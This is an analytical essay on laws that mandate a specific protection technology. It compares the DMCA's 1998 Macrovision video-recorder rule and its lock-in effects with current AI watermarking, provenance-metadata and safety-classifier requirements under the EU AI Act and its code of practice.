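# Laws That Require a Named Protection Technology: The DMCA's Macrovision Rule and Mandated AI Safety Methods

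## What it means for a law to require one technical method

Most product regulation states what a product must achieve or how its maker must build it. Occasionally a legislature goes further and names one technique. The US Congress did so in 1998, when the Digital Millennium Copyright Act required manufacturers to build analog video recorders that respond to the copy protection of one company, Macrovision. Lawmakers now face a similar choice with artificial intelligence. They may want the public to be able to tell that an AI system made a picture, or want AI systems to block requests for help with a nerve agent. Engineers have techniques for both jobs, but all of them are imperfect and still changing. Lawmakers have to decide whether to name one of them in a statute when a better one may come along.

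### How the techniques work

The main candidates for marking AI output are watermarks and provenance metadata. For blocking dangerous requests, the candidate is the safety classifier.

A watermark is a signal hidden in content, such as the pixels of an image or the word choices of a text, for a detector to find later. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that Google applies to its AI-generated images. After a model generates a picture, a neural network called the encoder changes the pixels by amounts too small for a viewer to notice. A second network, the decoder, later estimates whether a picture contains those changes. The decoder has neither the unmarked original nor the prompt, so the encoder has to create a pattern that almost never appears in unmarked pictures. The mark can also carry a payload, a short string of bits that might identify the model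 that made the picture. Invisibility, payload size and resistance to editing trade off against each other. *SynthID-Image* notes that a robust mark with a large payload would be trivial to make if it could be visible.

Provenance metadata is a record attached to a file that lists which tool made it and what edits followed. To sign it, the software computes a short digest of the file's contents, then signs the digest and the record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check whether the contents or the record have been altered. The signature doesn't prevent someone from deleting the record, and websites often strip metadata by accident. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey from the US government's standards institute, suggests pairing signed metadata with a watermark, because the watermark will probably survive as the file moves across platforms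 and the metadata gives fuller information to anyone who still receives it.

A safety classifier is a model that checks a user's request to another model, that model's reply, or both, and scores how likely the text is to fall into a forbidden category. If the score exceeds a set threshold, the system refuses the request or sends it to a more restricted model. Developers train the classifier on examples of dangerous and harmless text, so its quality depends a good deal on which attacks they thought to include.

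Watermark detectors and classifiers make the same two kinds of error because both score each item and flag it if the score reaches a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of unmarked (or harmless) items that are flagged, and the false negative rate is the share of marked (or dangerous) items that are not. Raising the threshold can reduce false positives but risks more false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. Reducing both requires a better detector. Metadata has no threshold, since a signature is either valid or not, but a person who relies on it can still make both kinds of error.

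| Technique | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | The detector reports a mark in a photograph that a person took | The detector misses the mark in an AI-made picture, perhaps after heavy cropping |
| Provenance metadata | A genuine photograph carries a record calling it synthetic | An AI-made picture arrives without its record and looks like any other file |
| Safety classifier | The system blocks a chemistry student's harmless question | The system answers a dangerous request that the user has disguised |

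The table does not cover one common misreading. If a generator never applied a watermark, a detector that finds none has made no error, but a viewer may well conclude that the picture is real. Gowal and colleagues therefore treat establishing a picture's provenance (its origin) as separate from the harder job of recognizing AI content in general.

### One law, drafted three ways

Suppose a legislature decides that AI images must be identifiable, and a company sells a watermark called Alphamark. A *named-method requirement* would read, "Every image generator shall embed Alphamark in its output." A *result-based requirement* would read, "Every image generator shall produce images that a free public detector can recognize as AI-made after ordinary editing." An *approved-list requirement* would read, "Every image generator shall mark its output by a technique on the standards agency's list, which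 the agency may revise."

Since the early 1990s a presidential order has told US federal agencies to "specify performance objectives" where feasible, as The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* recounts, and to leave the manner of compliance to the regulated party. How much choice this leaves depends on how closely the required result is tied to a particular technique. Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, separates rules aimed at one contributor to a problem from rules aimed at the problem itself. A rule that a detector must be able to recognize an image is of the first, narrower kind, while a ban on deceiving the public with synthetic images is broader and would leave a developer free to use no watermark at all. The narrower rule would have to limit false positives as well as false negatives, or a company could comply with a detector that flags every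 picture.

The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, reports the view that design rules and performance rules are two ends of a spectrum, with most regulation somewhere between. If the result-based draft defined "ordinary editing" by a test that only Alphamark could pass, it would in practice require Alphamark. Birnhack argues in *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law* that statutes that name no technology have repeatedly turned out to assume a particular one, and that the assumption becomes visible only when a newer technology arrives.

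A law can require a specific technical method through the documents it incorporates, even when its own text does not state the requirement. In 1977 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, had to correct the impression that its lighting standard left car makers free to avoid sealed-beam headlamps, in which bulb, reflector and lens form a single unit. The standard's text did not require sealed beams, but it incorporated two Society of Automotive Engineers specifications for them, dated 1965 and 1966, and compliance with these was compulsory. Anyone classifying an AI law likewise has to read the technical standards it cites to determine what a company may lawfully sell.

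### Clauses that let a method go

A legislature that names a method can still allow others by including an *equivalence clause*, which accepts any technique that does the job at least as well. Such a clause is difficult to apply because someone has to choose how to measure performance and judge whether a technique meets the standard.

The US safety standard for cars requires rearview mirrors and has no clause accepting equivalent technology. Manufacturers petitioned in 2014 and 2015 to be allowed to comply with cameras and screens instead, and NHTSA asked the public in a 2019 notice for evidence that cameras were as safe. The agency was concerned that headlight glare at night could spread across the image, as it had on prototype screens, and it knew of little research on how well drivers adapt. It was still collecting data in 2025. The United Nations vehicle regulation that most European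 countries use had accepted cameras in 2016, provided they passed a published set of performance tests. An equivalence clause in the American standard would have spared manufacturers from petitioning to rewrite the rule, but someone would still have had to determine whether the cameras were good enough.

A *sunset clause* makes the requirement expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so the old method doesn't stay in force just because nobody acts. The drawback is that a requirement can lapse while it is still useful and leave nothing in its place. American trucking has nearly the reverse arrangement, in which an exception to the requirement expires. According to PRIA, a service that summarizes federal rules, truck operators may use one company's camera system in place of the two mirrors that the regulations require, under an exemption that runs from January 2025 to January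 2030. When the exemption ends, the mirror requirement applies again by default.

### Whether the law leaves room for anything else

A requirement is *additive* if a company must use a method but may use others alongside it, and *exclusive* if the alternatives are forbidden. The American mirror rule is additive because a car must have mirrors but may also have cameras. Honda, for example, has sold cars in the United States since 2013 with a camera that shows the driver the right-hand lane. The old headlamp rule was exclusive. According to NHTSA (2007), a car's headlights had to be two 7-inch or four 5¾-inch round sealed-beam units, and manufacturers could not use other designs until the agency amended the standard to permit them.

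The difference matters a great deal to a newer method that might replace the required one. Under an additive watermark law, a developer could embed both Alphamark and a newer mark in the same picture. People would use the newer mark and attackers would try to defeat it, which would give its supporters the evidence they need when they ask for a change in the law. Under an exclusive law, developers couldn't deploy the newer mark at home, so its supporters would have to rely on laboratory tests or experience abroad.

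Additive rules still put a successor at a disadvantage, and in practice they can be almost exclusive. The developer pays for both methods, so the new one has to be worth its full cost on top of the old one. Some methods also interfere with each other. Two watermarks alter the same pixels, so the second may spoil the picture or disturb the first. And if much of a camera's appeal is that it replaces a car's mirrors, a law that permits cameras but still requires mirrors removes most of that appeal.

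### Three kinds of lock-in

People who say that a law "locked in" a technology may mean different things, and the evidence for each is different.

*Legal lock-in* means that the law keeps requiring a method after a better one exists. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, attributes much of it to what administrative lawyers call ossification. Changing a rule takes economic analysis, public comment, internal government review and preparation for lawsuits, so agencies put it off. For example, Toyota petitioned in 2013 for permission to sell headlights that reshape their beam around oncoming traffic, and NHTSA published a proposal in October 2018. Dickinson argues that general legal principles usually serve better than new technology statutes, but one of the article's examples shows that neutral wording doesn't prevent every problem. Congress tried to draft the 1976 Copyright Act without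 tying it to particular technologies, and home video recorders still produced disputes that nobody had foreseen. Evidence of legal lock-in would be a gap between the date a better method was ready and the date the law first accepted it.

*Market lock-in* means that equipment, contracts and habits keep a method in use whatever the law requires. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) gives the classic model, and *Path Dependence* (Puffert) works through it with numbers. Some adopters prefer technique A and others prefer B. At the start, a person who prefers B gets a payoff of 10 from B and 8 from A, and every earlier adoption of a technique adds 0.1 to its payoff. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even people who prefer B get a higher payoff from A, so all later adopters choose A. Early accidents or a statute can produce such a lead.

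In a variation of the model, the better technique loses. A starts at 10 and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. Beyond 30 adoptions B would be worth more to everyone, but each newcomer compares an established A with an untried B and picks A. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, by the economists Liebowitz and Margolis, questions whether real markets get stuck like this for long, because people who can see that B is better have a reason to act. B's owner, for instance, could sell below cost at first and recover the money later. That is a fair point about markets, but it fails when the law requires A exclusively, because B's owner may not sell B at any price. The cleanest way to tell whether the law or the market is holding a method in place is to see whether users drop it or stay with it after the law stops requiring it.

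*Research lock-in* means that effort goes into the required method and away from possible successors, or that people are afraid to look for its flaws. Liebowitz and Margolis describe a model by the economist Robin Cowan in which nobody knows at first how good the competing technologies are. Each trial of a technology improves it and reduces uncertainty about it, so the one people tried first keeps looking safer, even if it is worse. A legal requirement amounts to a very large number of trials of a single technology. Signs of research lock-in would be a fall in funding, patents or papers on the alternatives after the law took effect, compared with a similar field that had no such law, and researchers who report dropping or withholding work for legal reasons. This is the hardest kind of lock-in to demonstrate, because the missing successor may never have been developed.

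### What would count as proof

The survival of an old method proves little by itself, since the method may simply be good. Liebowitz and Margolis sort the possibilities into three degrees, using the contest between the VHS and Beta videotape formats. If the formats were equally good, the victory of VHS did no harm. If Beta turned out to be better but nobody could have known it at the time, the result was unlucky, and no feasible choice would have avoided it. Only if people knew, or could have known, that Beta was worth the cost of choosing it, and ended up with VHS anyway, was there an error that somebody could have corrected. (Their own view is that VHS was not the inferior format.)

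Puffert objects that lock-in is interesting exactly because it can happen before anyone knows what the alternatives are worth. This objection is especially strong for legislation. A legislature cannot know which watermark will be best in ten years, but it can know that the answer may change, and it can include an equivalence clause or a sunset clause when it passes the law. Not knowing which method will turn out to be better is therefore a weaker excuse for a lawmaker than for someone buying a video recorder.

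Showing that a law caused lock-in therefore requires establishing three facts: a better successor existed, it stayed out or arrived late, and the law was the cause. "Better" has to account for the cost of switching, or any small improvement would count as evidence of lock-in. Car mirrors and cameras show how hard these facts can be to establish. The American rule keeps cameras from replacing mirrors on ordinary cars, but in 2025 the regulator still considered it an open question whether cameras are better. The cause is also uncertain, because dozens of countries had allowed cameras under the United Nations regulation, yet by October 2019 manufacturers had put only two models without mirrors on sale worldwide.

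## What the DMCA required of video recorders, and what followed

Video recorders are an easier case than car mirrors because production has ended and the rule's whole history can be examined. Congress passed the rule in October 1998, and it took full effect in 2000, just as DVD players were starting to replace the machines it covered. Macrovision's protection came to be included in nearly every device that played or recorded films, and remained there for years. How much of this was due to the rule is harder to determine, because patents, private licences and another part of the same statute also favoured its use.

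### How Macrovision spoiled a copy

An analog video signal carries a picture line by line, with a short gap after each pass down the screen. A brief dip in the signal, called the synchronizing pulse, marks the start of each line. Because signals arrive at different strengths, a recorder contains an automatic gain control, a circuit that turns weak signals up and strong ones down before they reach the tape. Every pulse should have the same depth, so the circuit measures that depth to gauge the signal's strength.

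Macrovision put extra pulses in the gap, where viewers do not see them, and followed each with a spike far brighter than white. The recorder's gain control measures the drop from spike to pulse, registers a much stronger signal than there is, and turns the picture down. Because the height of the spikes changes over time, the copy darkens and brightens as it plays. HotHardware's *Don't Bring Digital Knife To An Analog Gunfight* describes the result as "wildly fluctuating artifacts". Most televisions show the original normally because their gain controls react differently.

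Macrovision's second technique, colorstripe, altered the color burst on some groups of lines. The burst is a short signal at the start of each line that serves as the reference for its hues. The change has little effect on a television's picture because the television averages the reference over many lines, but a recorder corrects color more quickly, so the copy shows stripes across the picture.

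On a videocassette, the signals are part of the recording. Duplicating plants added them with a "processor box" (Macrovision, 2003). A DVD holds only a few trigger bits, which make the player generate the signals at its analog output. Copying a DVD onto VHS therefore produced the same ruined tape as copying from one VHS recorder to another.

Macrovision's protection relies on a quirk in video recorders rather than on encrypting the film. Other companies build those recorders and could design the quirk away, so Macrovision had an interest in a law about their machines even though its own product already worked.

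Earlier systems had failed because of the same dependence. The best known, Copyguard, weakened the pulses that hold a picture steady, to disrupt recorders without affecting televisions. Some televisions also lost the picture, and newer recorders could handle the weakened pulses. Macrovision reached the market in 1985 with a method that disrupted more recorders and fewer televisions.

The film studios still wanted a law. The Los Angeles Times' *VCR Anti-Copying Device Urged* reports that Jack Valenti, the head of their trade association, asked Congress at a 1986 Senate hearing to require an anti-copying device in every recorder, at a cost of less than 15 cents a unit. The device would have looked for a marker on the cassette and interrupted the picture every 30 seconds if someone tried to copy it. Recorders would have been designed to respond to the marker, whereas Macrovision interfered with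 their normal operation. James Fifield, who ran the video company CBS/Fox, said the studios needed a statute because a manufacturer that installed the device voluntarily would lose customers to one that did not. The manufacturers answered that the studios could show no losses, since few people would spend $6 or $8 on a rental and a blank tape when the rental alone cost $1. Congress did not act on the request.

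### The terms of section 1201(k)

Twelve years later the studios got a recorder mandate for Macrovision's gain-control technology. Section 1201(k) of the U.S. Code's copyright title, part of *Circumvention of copyright protection systems*, forbids anyone to make, import or sell a covered recorder that does not "conform" to that technology. The start date depended on the type of recorder.

| Type of analog recorder | When it had to conform |
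|---|---|
| VHS recorder | 18 months after enactment, so from late April 2000 |
| 8mm camcorder | The same date |
| Beta recorder | The same date, but only once Americans had bought 1,000 in a calendar year |
| 8mm recorder that is not a camcorder | The same date, but only once Americans had bought 20,000 in a calendar year |
| Any other analog cassette recorder with an input for the American broadcast format | The same date |

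The two sales thresholds exempted products that very few people were buying. The last row would have applied to any analog tape format invented later.

A second set of duties began on the day of enactment. If a VHS or 8mm model already responded to the gain-control signal, its manufacturer could not redesign it to stop responding. The same ban applied to colorstripe, except for camcorders. An established manufacturer whose models had never responded to colorstripe could keep selling them, but a company entering the business had to build in the response from its first model.

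A recorder could conform to the gain-control technology either by detecting the signal and not recording, or by making a recording that plays back with "a meaningfully distorted or degraded display". Congress left the circuitry to the manufacturer, so this half of the rule looks like a result-based requirement, but the rule specified which signal the recorder had to respond to. A recorder that responded correctly to another company's signal would still have been illegal if it made clean copies of a Macrovision tape.

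Congress also limited how studios and broadcasters could use the signals. They could block copying of prerecorded tapes and discs, and of films that a viewer selects and pays for individually. On a subscription channel they could block only copies of a copy, so a viewer could tape the program once. They could not use the signals on ordinary broadcast television. The rule did not cover professional recorders, secondhand recorders, or the pictures that a camcorder takes through its own lens.

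The subsection refers to "automatic gain control copy control technology" and "colorstripe copy control technology" without naming Macrovision, and gives these terms the meanings that the two industries commonly attached to them on the date of enactment. This fixed the required method as of that date. If Macrovision had later invented a better signal that worked on some other part of the recorder, manufacturers would have had no duty to make their recorders respond to it.

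The subsection has no sunset clause and no clause allowing equivalent methods, and it gives no agency the power to update the definitions. Congress included provisions like these elsewhere. In the same act, it set a new form of protection for boat-hull designs to expire after two years and ordered two studies of its effects. It also told the Librarian of Congress to reconsider exceptions to the ban on breaking access controls every three years. In the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, it had let the Secretary of Commerce certify substitutes for the copying control that act required.

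The rule applied only to recorders. A recorder could also respond to other protection signals, and studios were free to use a rival technology or none.

### The bargain behind the rule

Section 1201(k) began as a private agreement between the film industry and the electronics manufacturers, as Senator Orrin Hatch, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, explained in the Congressional Record (1998) for October 12. Hatch then entered into the record a letter from William Krepick, Macrovision's president, setting out what the company would do in return.

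Krepick acknowledged the "unique position" the law would give Macrovision and promised not to abuse it. The company would license its technology on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, a standard-setting phrase that means a fair price available to everyone. Makers of the consumer recorders that had to respond to the technology would pay no royalties. Certain other manufacturers would pay modest initial and annual fees, and makers of set-top boxes would pay royalties on reasonable terms. Macrovision would change the technologies only after the industries had reached consensus, though Krepick expected no material changes. The studios, electronics firms and computer firms would also set up a forum to handle cases where the signals disturbed a legitimate picture.

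These promises answered the worry that the owner of a patented method named in a law can charge whatever it likes, but Macrovision made them only in a letter. The statute contains no price limit and no duty to license, and Krepick stated that Macrovision would not have made the commitments without the legislation.

The letter also contains two facts that bear directly on causation. Macrovision's licences already required manufacturers to make their American recorders respond to the signals, and Krepick offered to delete that term because the statute would now impose the same requirement. The licences for the two encryption systems then in use for DVDs also required players to put Macrovision on their analog outputs. So before Congress acted, contracts already covered many recorders as well as players for the format that would succeed the videocassette. Macrovision's sales brochure *It Only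 Takes One VCR To Make Illegal Copies* (1997) explained how film owners could protect their DVDs by signing an agreement with the company.

### Senators called it narrow, the company called it a standard

The senators who spoke about the rule stressed its limits. In the Senate debate of October 8, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Digital Millennium Copyright Act* (1998), Patrick Leahy said that the provisions created no obligations for digital technology and set no precedent for Congress to choose protection technologies by statute. "Generally, Congress should not establish technology specific rules," Leahy added, because technology develops best in response to the market. Hatch agreed and described the subsection as "entirely without prejudice to digital technologies".

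John Ashcroft had a more technical concern, the act's no-mandate clause, which he had written. Under that clause, nothing in section 1201 requires a product to respond to any particular protection measure "so long as" the product does not otherwise break the bans on circumvention tools. Some people had found the clause circular, but Ashcroft argued that the recorder rule now gave it a sensible meaning, namely that manufacturers were generally free of design mandates, except for "a single, very limited, and carefully defined mandate" for analog recorders.

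Two weeks later, Macrovision described the rule much more broadly. In a press release headed "Macrovision copy protection to become industry standard", Macrovision (1998) quoted its chairman, John Ryan, as pleased that Congress had recognized the technology as the standard for DVDs, "other new digital media" and digital pay-per-view, as well as for analog tape. Subsection (k) covers analog cassette recorders and imposes nothing on DVD players or cable boxes. But the release was aimed at customers and investors, and a studio executive deciding what to buy was more likely to see it than a floor statement about the subsection's scope. The senators' disclaimers also did not bind later Congresses, and the rule came up as a precedent at a 2002 hearing.

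### What happened on devices outside the rule

Digital recorders are close to a control group because Section 1201(k) did not cover them. If Macrovision stayed in use because of the statute, makers of digital recorders should have dropped it.

Many digital recorders kept the protection. According to the 2003 slides, some hard-disk recorders detected the signal at their input and regenerated it at their analog output, so that a viewer could store a film but not make a good tape of it. Others would not store the film. Macrovision wrote in its annual report to investors, the *Form 10-K* for 2008, that manufacturers had designed DVD recorders to reject protected analog input. In Japan, an industry directive had required all digital recorders to respond to gain-control protection since 1997, a year before the American statute. In February 1997, Macrovision licensed a Japanese manufacturer for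 digital players and recorders under a *Digital Versatile Disc Player / Digital Video Cassette Recorder License Agreement* (1997).

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (2006) and eight other groups, including library associations and electronics makers, gave a contrary account in a court brief. They asserted that the signal had "no impact whatsoever" on digital copies. Both sides had an interest in how effective the signal appeared. Their claims are also less opposed than they seem, because the false pulses do not disrupt a digital recorder as they do a VHS machine. A digital recorder makes a good copy unless its manufacturer has programmed it to detect the signal and stop, and evidently only some manufacturers did this.

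The pattern continued with Blu-ray and HD DVD. Macrovision (2006) announced in May that the private body licensing copy protection for both formats had made Macrovision's analog protection a requirement of the specification. No statute obliged that body to do so. Its rules covered digital players, and Congress had limited the mandate to analog tape eight years earlier.

Digital recorders are an imperfect control group because their makers had other reasons to cooperate, including the need for licences to play DVDs and the risk of a lawsuit under the act's general ban on circumvention tools. But those reasons are separate from section 1201(k), and they were enough to keep the method in use on many products that the section did not cover.

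### The rival signal

The main alternative for analog outputs was CGMS-A, the Copy Generation Management System for Analog. It puts a few bits in the gap between pictures to mark whether the film can be copied freely, for one generation only, or not at all. It does not alter the picture, and unlike Macrovision's pulses, it can permit one copy while forbidding copies of that copy.

CGMS-A works only on recorders built to read it. An ordinary VHS recorder of 1998 would have copied a film that carried no other protection. Macrovision (1999) counted over 550 million such machines worldwide, so a studio that wanted to stop tape copying in 1998 had little reason to prefer CGMS-A. It was arguably the better design for new digital recorders, and a 2005 bill on the so-called analog hole would have required devices to comply with it.

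CGMS-A was used alongside Macrovision, as one would expect under a rule that required one technology without forbidding others. *A Promising Future* (Williams, Rajagopaian and Bauer, 2006) lists CGMS-A among the signals that the Blu-ray and HD DVD licence required on all analog outputs, and the same licence included Macrovision. A year earlier, Macrovision (2005) had announced that Microsoft was licensing Macrovision's patents and copyrights on both its own protection and CGMS-A signalling. A manufacturer could not sell an analog tape recorder that obeyed CGMS-A and ignored Macrovision, but it is hard to see who would have wanted to, since companies had stopped investing in analog tape development by the time CGMS-A mattered.

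### Following the money

Macrovision's accounts give only a rough picture of whether the DMCA made the company rich, and if so, when and through whom, because it kept buying and selling businesses and reported its copy protection together with other products.

Macrovision's revenue came from studios, which paid to use the signal, and from makers of players and set-top boxes. The recorder makers covered by the rule did not contribute, since Krepick had promised them free licences. The Los Angeles Times' *A Near-Lock on Content Security* (2001) put the film industry's share of revenue at about 60 percent, and the company expected total revenue of $103 million to $108 million for 2002. Studios were using the signal on about 70 percent of DVD films but only about 35 percent of prerecorded tapes. DVDs produced much better copies than tapes did, and most homes with a DVD player also had a video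 recorder, the only other equipment needed to copy a DVD.

The rule could help Macrovision without directly earning it any money. Copy protection on a DVD was worth buying only if it worked on the video recorder connected to the DVD player, and section 1201(k) required new recorders to respond to it.

That value shrank as people stopped using tape. Macrovision's revenue in a category made up mostly of copy protection for studios fell from $55.2 million in 2006 to $46.7 million in 2007, which the company attributed to lost customers and lower prices. In 2008 copy-protection revenue from studios fell by another $15.7 million, mainly because new contracts were cheaper. Revenue from electronics manufacturers, however, rose from $50.7 million in 2006 to $94.1 million in 2007, with much of the growth in digital set-top boxes, which the statute did not cover.

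Macrovision renamed itself Rovi in 2009. In its *Form 10-K* for 2014, Rovi told investors that some customers now regarded analog protection as less important than digital methods. The following year its total revenue fell from $542.3 million to $526.3 million, and Rovi gave lower analog protection revenue as the main reason. The lower revenue does not necessarily mean that manufacturers used the technology less, because most of the large ones had by then paid once for a perpetual licence and could go on building it in without paying again.

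Funai, the Japanese company generally reported to be the last maker of VHS recorders, stopped production in 2016. Congress has not repealed the mandate, but there are no longer any new recorders for it to cover.

### Macrovision v. Sima

The most aggressive use of the DMCA on Macrovision's behalf relied on a different subsection, 1201(b), an anti-circumvention rule that names no technology. It bans products that are primarily designed or marketed to defeat a measure that "effectively protects" a copyright owner's rights, and products that have little other commercial use.

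In 2005 Macrovision sued Sima Products, a small electronics firm, over its CopyThis! and GoDVD lines, which convert analog video to digital form (EFF, 2017). According to the brief from the industry association and its allies, the converter digitized a DVD player's analog output, and the Macrovision signal was lost in the conversion. The converter could then turn the digital picture back into an analog signal that a VHS recorder would copy cleanly. The district court found that the products eliminated the protection and granted a preliminary injunction, which Sima appealed.

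EFF and other groups signed the brief in support of Sima, so it gives only one side. Its arguments are still useful because they address how the two subsections fit together. One is that Macrovision does not protect anything "in the ordinary course of its operation", as the statute demands, because it works only by exploiting a flaw that section 1201(k) forbids manufacturers to fix. Another is that a measure that spoils tape copies but leaves digital copying open is like a lock on the back door of a house with no lock on the front. A third, based on Ashcroft's no-mandate clause, is that if digital products need not respond to a signal, a product that merely fails to preserve one has not circumvented anything.

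The first argument overstates the effect of the recorder rule. Macrovision had already been spoiling copies for thirteen years when Congress passed the rule. The Los Angeles Times reported in December 2001 that the system worked on about 95 percent of all video recorders, though the duty to conform had been in force for only twenty months. Most of those recorders must have been made before then, so they were vulnerable to Macrovision even though the law did not require it. The groups wrote that many recorders had ignored the signal before the mandate. Some surely did, but they were probably few if the system worked on 95 percent of recorders in 2001.

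The argument from the no-mandate clause is much stronger. According to the brief, the court relied partly on Sima's failure to buy a chip from Philips that could have put the Macrovision signal back after conversion. On that reasoning a maker of digital converters has to carry one company's signal through its product. Hatch and Leahy had said that the act would impose no such duty on digital equipment. Macrovision replied that nothing in section 1201 distinguishes between protection that acts by itself and protection that needs a response from the recorder, which is true of the wording but leaves the no-mandate clause with little to do. (Naming a product CopyThis! cannot have helped Sima either, given that the statute looks at marketing.)

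A general ban on circumvention thus did something that Congress had deliberately kept the specific mandate from doing. It would have done the same for any widely used protection, even if Congress had written no rule for video recorders.

### Did the rule cause lock-in?

Five separate forces favored Macrovision, and section 1201(k) was one of the last to arrive.

| Force | What it did |
|---|---|
| Patents | Stopped rivals from selling the same technique |
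| Macrovision's own licences | Required licensed manufacturers to make American recorders respond, until the statute replaced that term |
| DVD licences | Required players to add the signal at their analog outputs |
| Section 1201(b) | Exposed sellers of products that removed the signal to lawsuits |
| Section 1201(k) | Required every home analog recorder for the American market to respond |

The law in the last row added coverage of manufacturers that had no licence, and a guarantee that licensed ones would not redesign their machines once a contract ended. That guarantee was valuable because Fifield's point from 1986 still held. Buyers preferred a recorder that copied everything, so each manufacturer had a reason to build one. No one can observe how many would have done so, because Macrovision gave up its contractual requirement in exchange for the law. Section 1201(k) should be compared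 with a market that has private contracts, and the difference between the two looks modest.

In one sense the DMCA did create legal lock-in, because it kept requiring the old method. The subsection was still in the 2011 edition of the Code, with its definitions fixed in 1998. But no better method of preventing copying onto analog tape seems to have appeared. CGMS-A was more flexible on new digital equipment and was adopted there, but the rule did not apply to that equipment. Using CGMS-A for tape would have required new recorders in every home.

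The rule did keep one improvement off the market, a recorder that ignored the false pulses. Consumers would have liked it, but it was exactly what Congress meant to forbid. This should not be called lock-in, because by that standard any successful prohibition would count as lock-in.

The evidence of market lock-in is better. In its 2008 annual report, Macrovision told investors that a rival analog system was unlikely to displace its own because persuading hardware makers to adopt the rival and build it into their devices would take years. Macrovision had reason to tell investors this, but an installed base is a familiar explanation for lock-in, and here it consisted mainly of DVD players and set-top boxes. An analyst quoted by the Los Angeles Times in 2001 gave a simpler reason for expecting studios to renew their contracts, which was that there was "nothing else like Macrovision on the market".

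Research lock-in is harder to judge. Krepick's promise to change the signals only by consensus, and the expectation of no material change, suggest that nobody planned to improve analog protection much after 1998. Studios and technology firms kept developing digital protection, and in 2007 Macrovision bought BD+, a renewable system for Blu-ray discs. Films were moving to digital formats, so one would expect work to shift from analog to digital protection with or without the statute.

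Section 1201(k) probably strengthened Macrovision's hold on analog recorders for a few years but did not cause its wider dominance. According to the brief in the Sima case, the signal could distort the picture when a television converted it for a high-definition display, which was increasingly common by 2006. Macrovision conceded that the signal interfered with some televisions. Studios could respond by leaving the signal off their discs, but a recorder maker with a better idea would have had to persuade Congress to amend the act. The harm was modest largely because the VHS market collapsed before this became a serious problem.

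## What AI laws now require: a method, a result or a standard

China's law is the only one of the main AI laws on marking and filtering that specifies a technique as exactly as section 1201(k) did for video recorders. The technique is a line of text inside a file, whereas Congress specified a patented signal that one company sold. The European Union and California require results, and none of the statutes discussed here requires a safety classifier by name.

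Companies may commit to particular methods even when a statute leaves the choice to them. European law lets companies choose how to mark AI output, but Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft have all signed a code that commits them to two specific kinds of mark.

### Europe asks for a result

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act applies to providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market. If a system generates audio, images, video or text, its provider must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make sure people can detect that it is AI-made. The marks and detectors must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

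Those four adjectives take the place of a technical specification. In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) published guidelines that define them. A solution is effective if it finds the provider's own marks and so lets people recognize that provider's output. It is reliable if it can tell AI content from other content in normal conditions, so both false positives and misses count. It is robust if it can still do so after common edits and deliberate attacks. It is interoperable if it works with other companies' marking and detection tools, whatever technique each company uses. The definitions don't set a maximum error rate or list the edits a mark must survive, so regulators will have to judge each solution against what was feasible.

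The Act's preamble lists watermarks, metadata, cryptographic proofs of origin, logging and fingerprinting as possible techniques, and allows others. With logging or fingerprinting, the provider keeps a record of its outputs, or short digests of them, and compares a suspect file with that record. The Commission accepts a single technique or a combination, provided the whole solution meets the four tests.

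Providers must match the "state of the art", which the guidelines define as what practitioners accept as good practice at a given time, excluding research that is still experimental. They don't have to use a technique that nobody has yet brought to market. Providers must adapt as good practice changes, so the requirement can tighten without any amendment. The law would not require a much better watermark on the day a laboratory published it, but a provider could use it at once if it passed the four tests.

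The required strength of the mark also depends on the product. An AI system in a car's navigation unit may use metadata alone if the manufacturer keeps the output inside the unit, because that output is unlikely to deceive anyone. A company may not need to mark strictly technical output, such as an engineering design, if only a few of its own staff will see it.

The duty began on August 2, 2026 for new systems. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which had come into force days earlier, gave providers of systems already on the market four more months. They had to comply by December 2, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

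### How a free choice narrows to two techniques

Providers still have to decide what to build, and most will start from the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which has less legal authority than the Act. Six independent experts wrote it in consultation with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments. The Commission published it on June 10, 2026, and signing it is voluntary.

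Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) reports that a signatory generally has to combine digitally signed metadata with an invisible watermark, because the drafters concluded that no single technique currently satisfies Article 50(2) for images, audio, video or text inside a document file. Forensic detection, which looks for signs of AI generation in unmarked content, is optional because the drafters thought it too immature to require. Fingerprinting and logging are also optional.

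The guidelines allow a single technique if it meets every requirement, but the code assumes that none does. A provider that relied on a watermark alone would be within its rights, though it would have to argue against the conclusion of a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

The code specifies metadata that is signed, time-stamped and tamper-evident, but names no product. IPTC (2026), a technical standards body for the news media, concluded that only C2PA meets those criteria. C2PA is a specification for signed metadata, named after the industry coalition that maintains it. IPTC is hardly neutral, since C2PA has adopted one of its metadata fields, but its conclusion is plausible. A company could design its own signed format, but it would then have to persuade others to support it. There is no comparable leading technology for the watermark, which a signatory may build or buy.

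The Commission has given companies good reasons to sign the code. Supervisors will check mainly whether signatories keep to it, and may treat compliance as a mitigating factor when setting fines. A company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies with the law. The guidelines recommend that it compare its own measures with the code's in a "gap analysis", and warn that it may receive more requests for information and for access to its systems. The European Commission (2026) reported that about 190 organizations had signed by the end of July 2026, roughly half of them small and recent companies. A later version of its list has 95 signatories to the part on marking, including some firms that sell marking and detection tools.

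Suppose a developer invents a watermark so durable that metadata adds nothing. If the developer has not signed the code, it can drop the metadata and defend that choice to regulators. If it has signed, it must keep the metadata alongside the watermark or give up the benefits of signing for that part of the code. Either course is much easier than getting Congress to amend a statute. Still, the cautious choice is to do what the code describes, and large companies with lawyers tend to be cautious.

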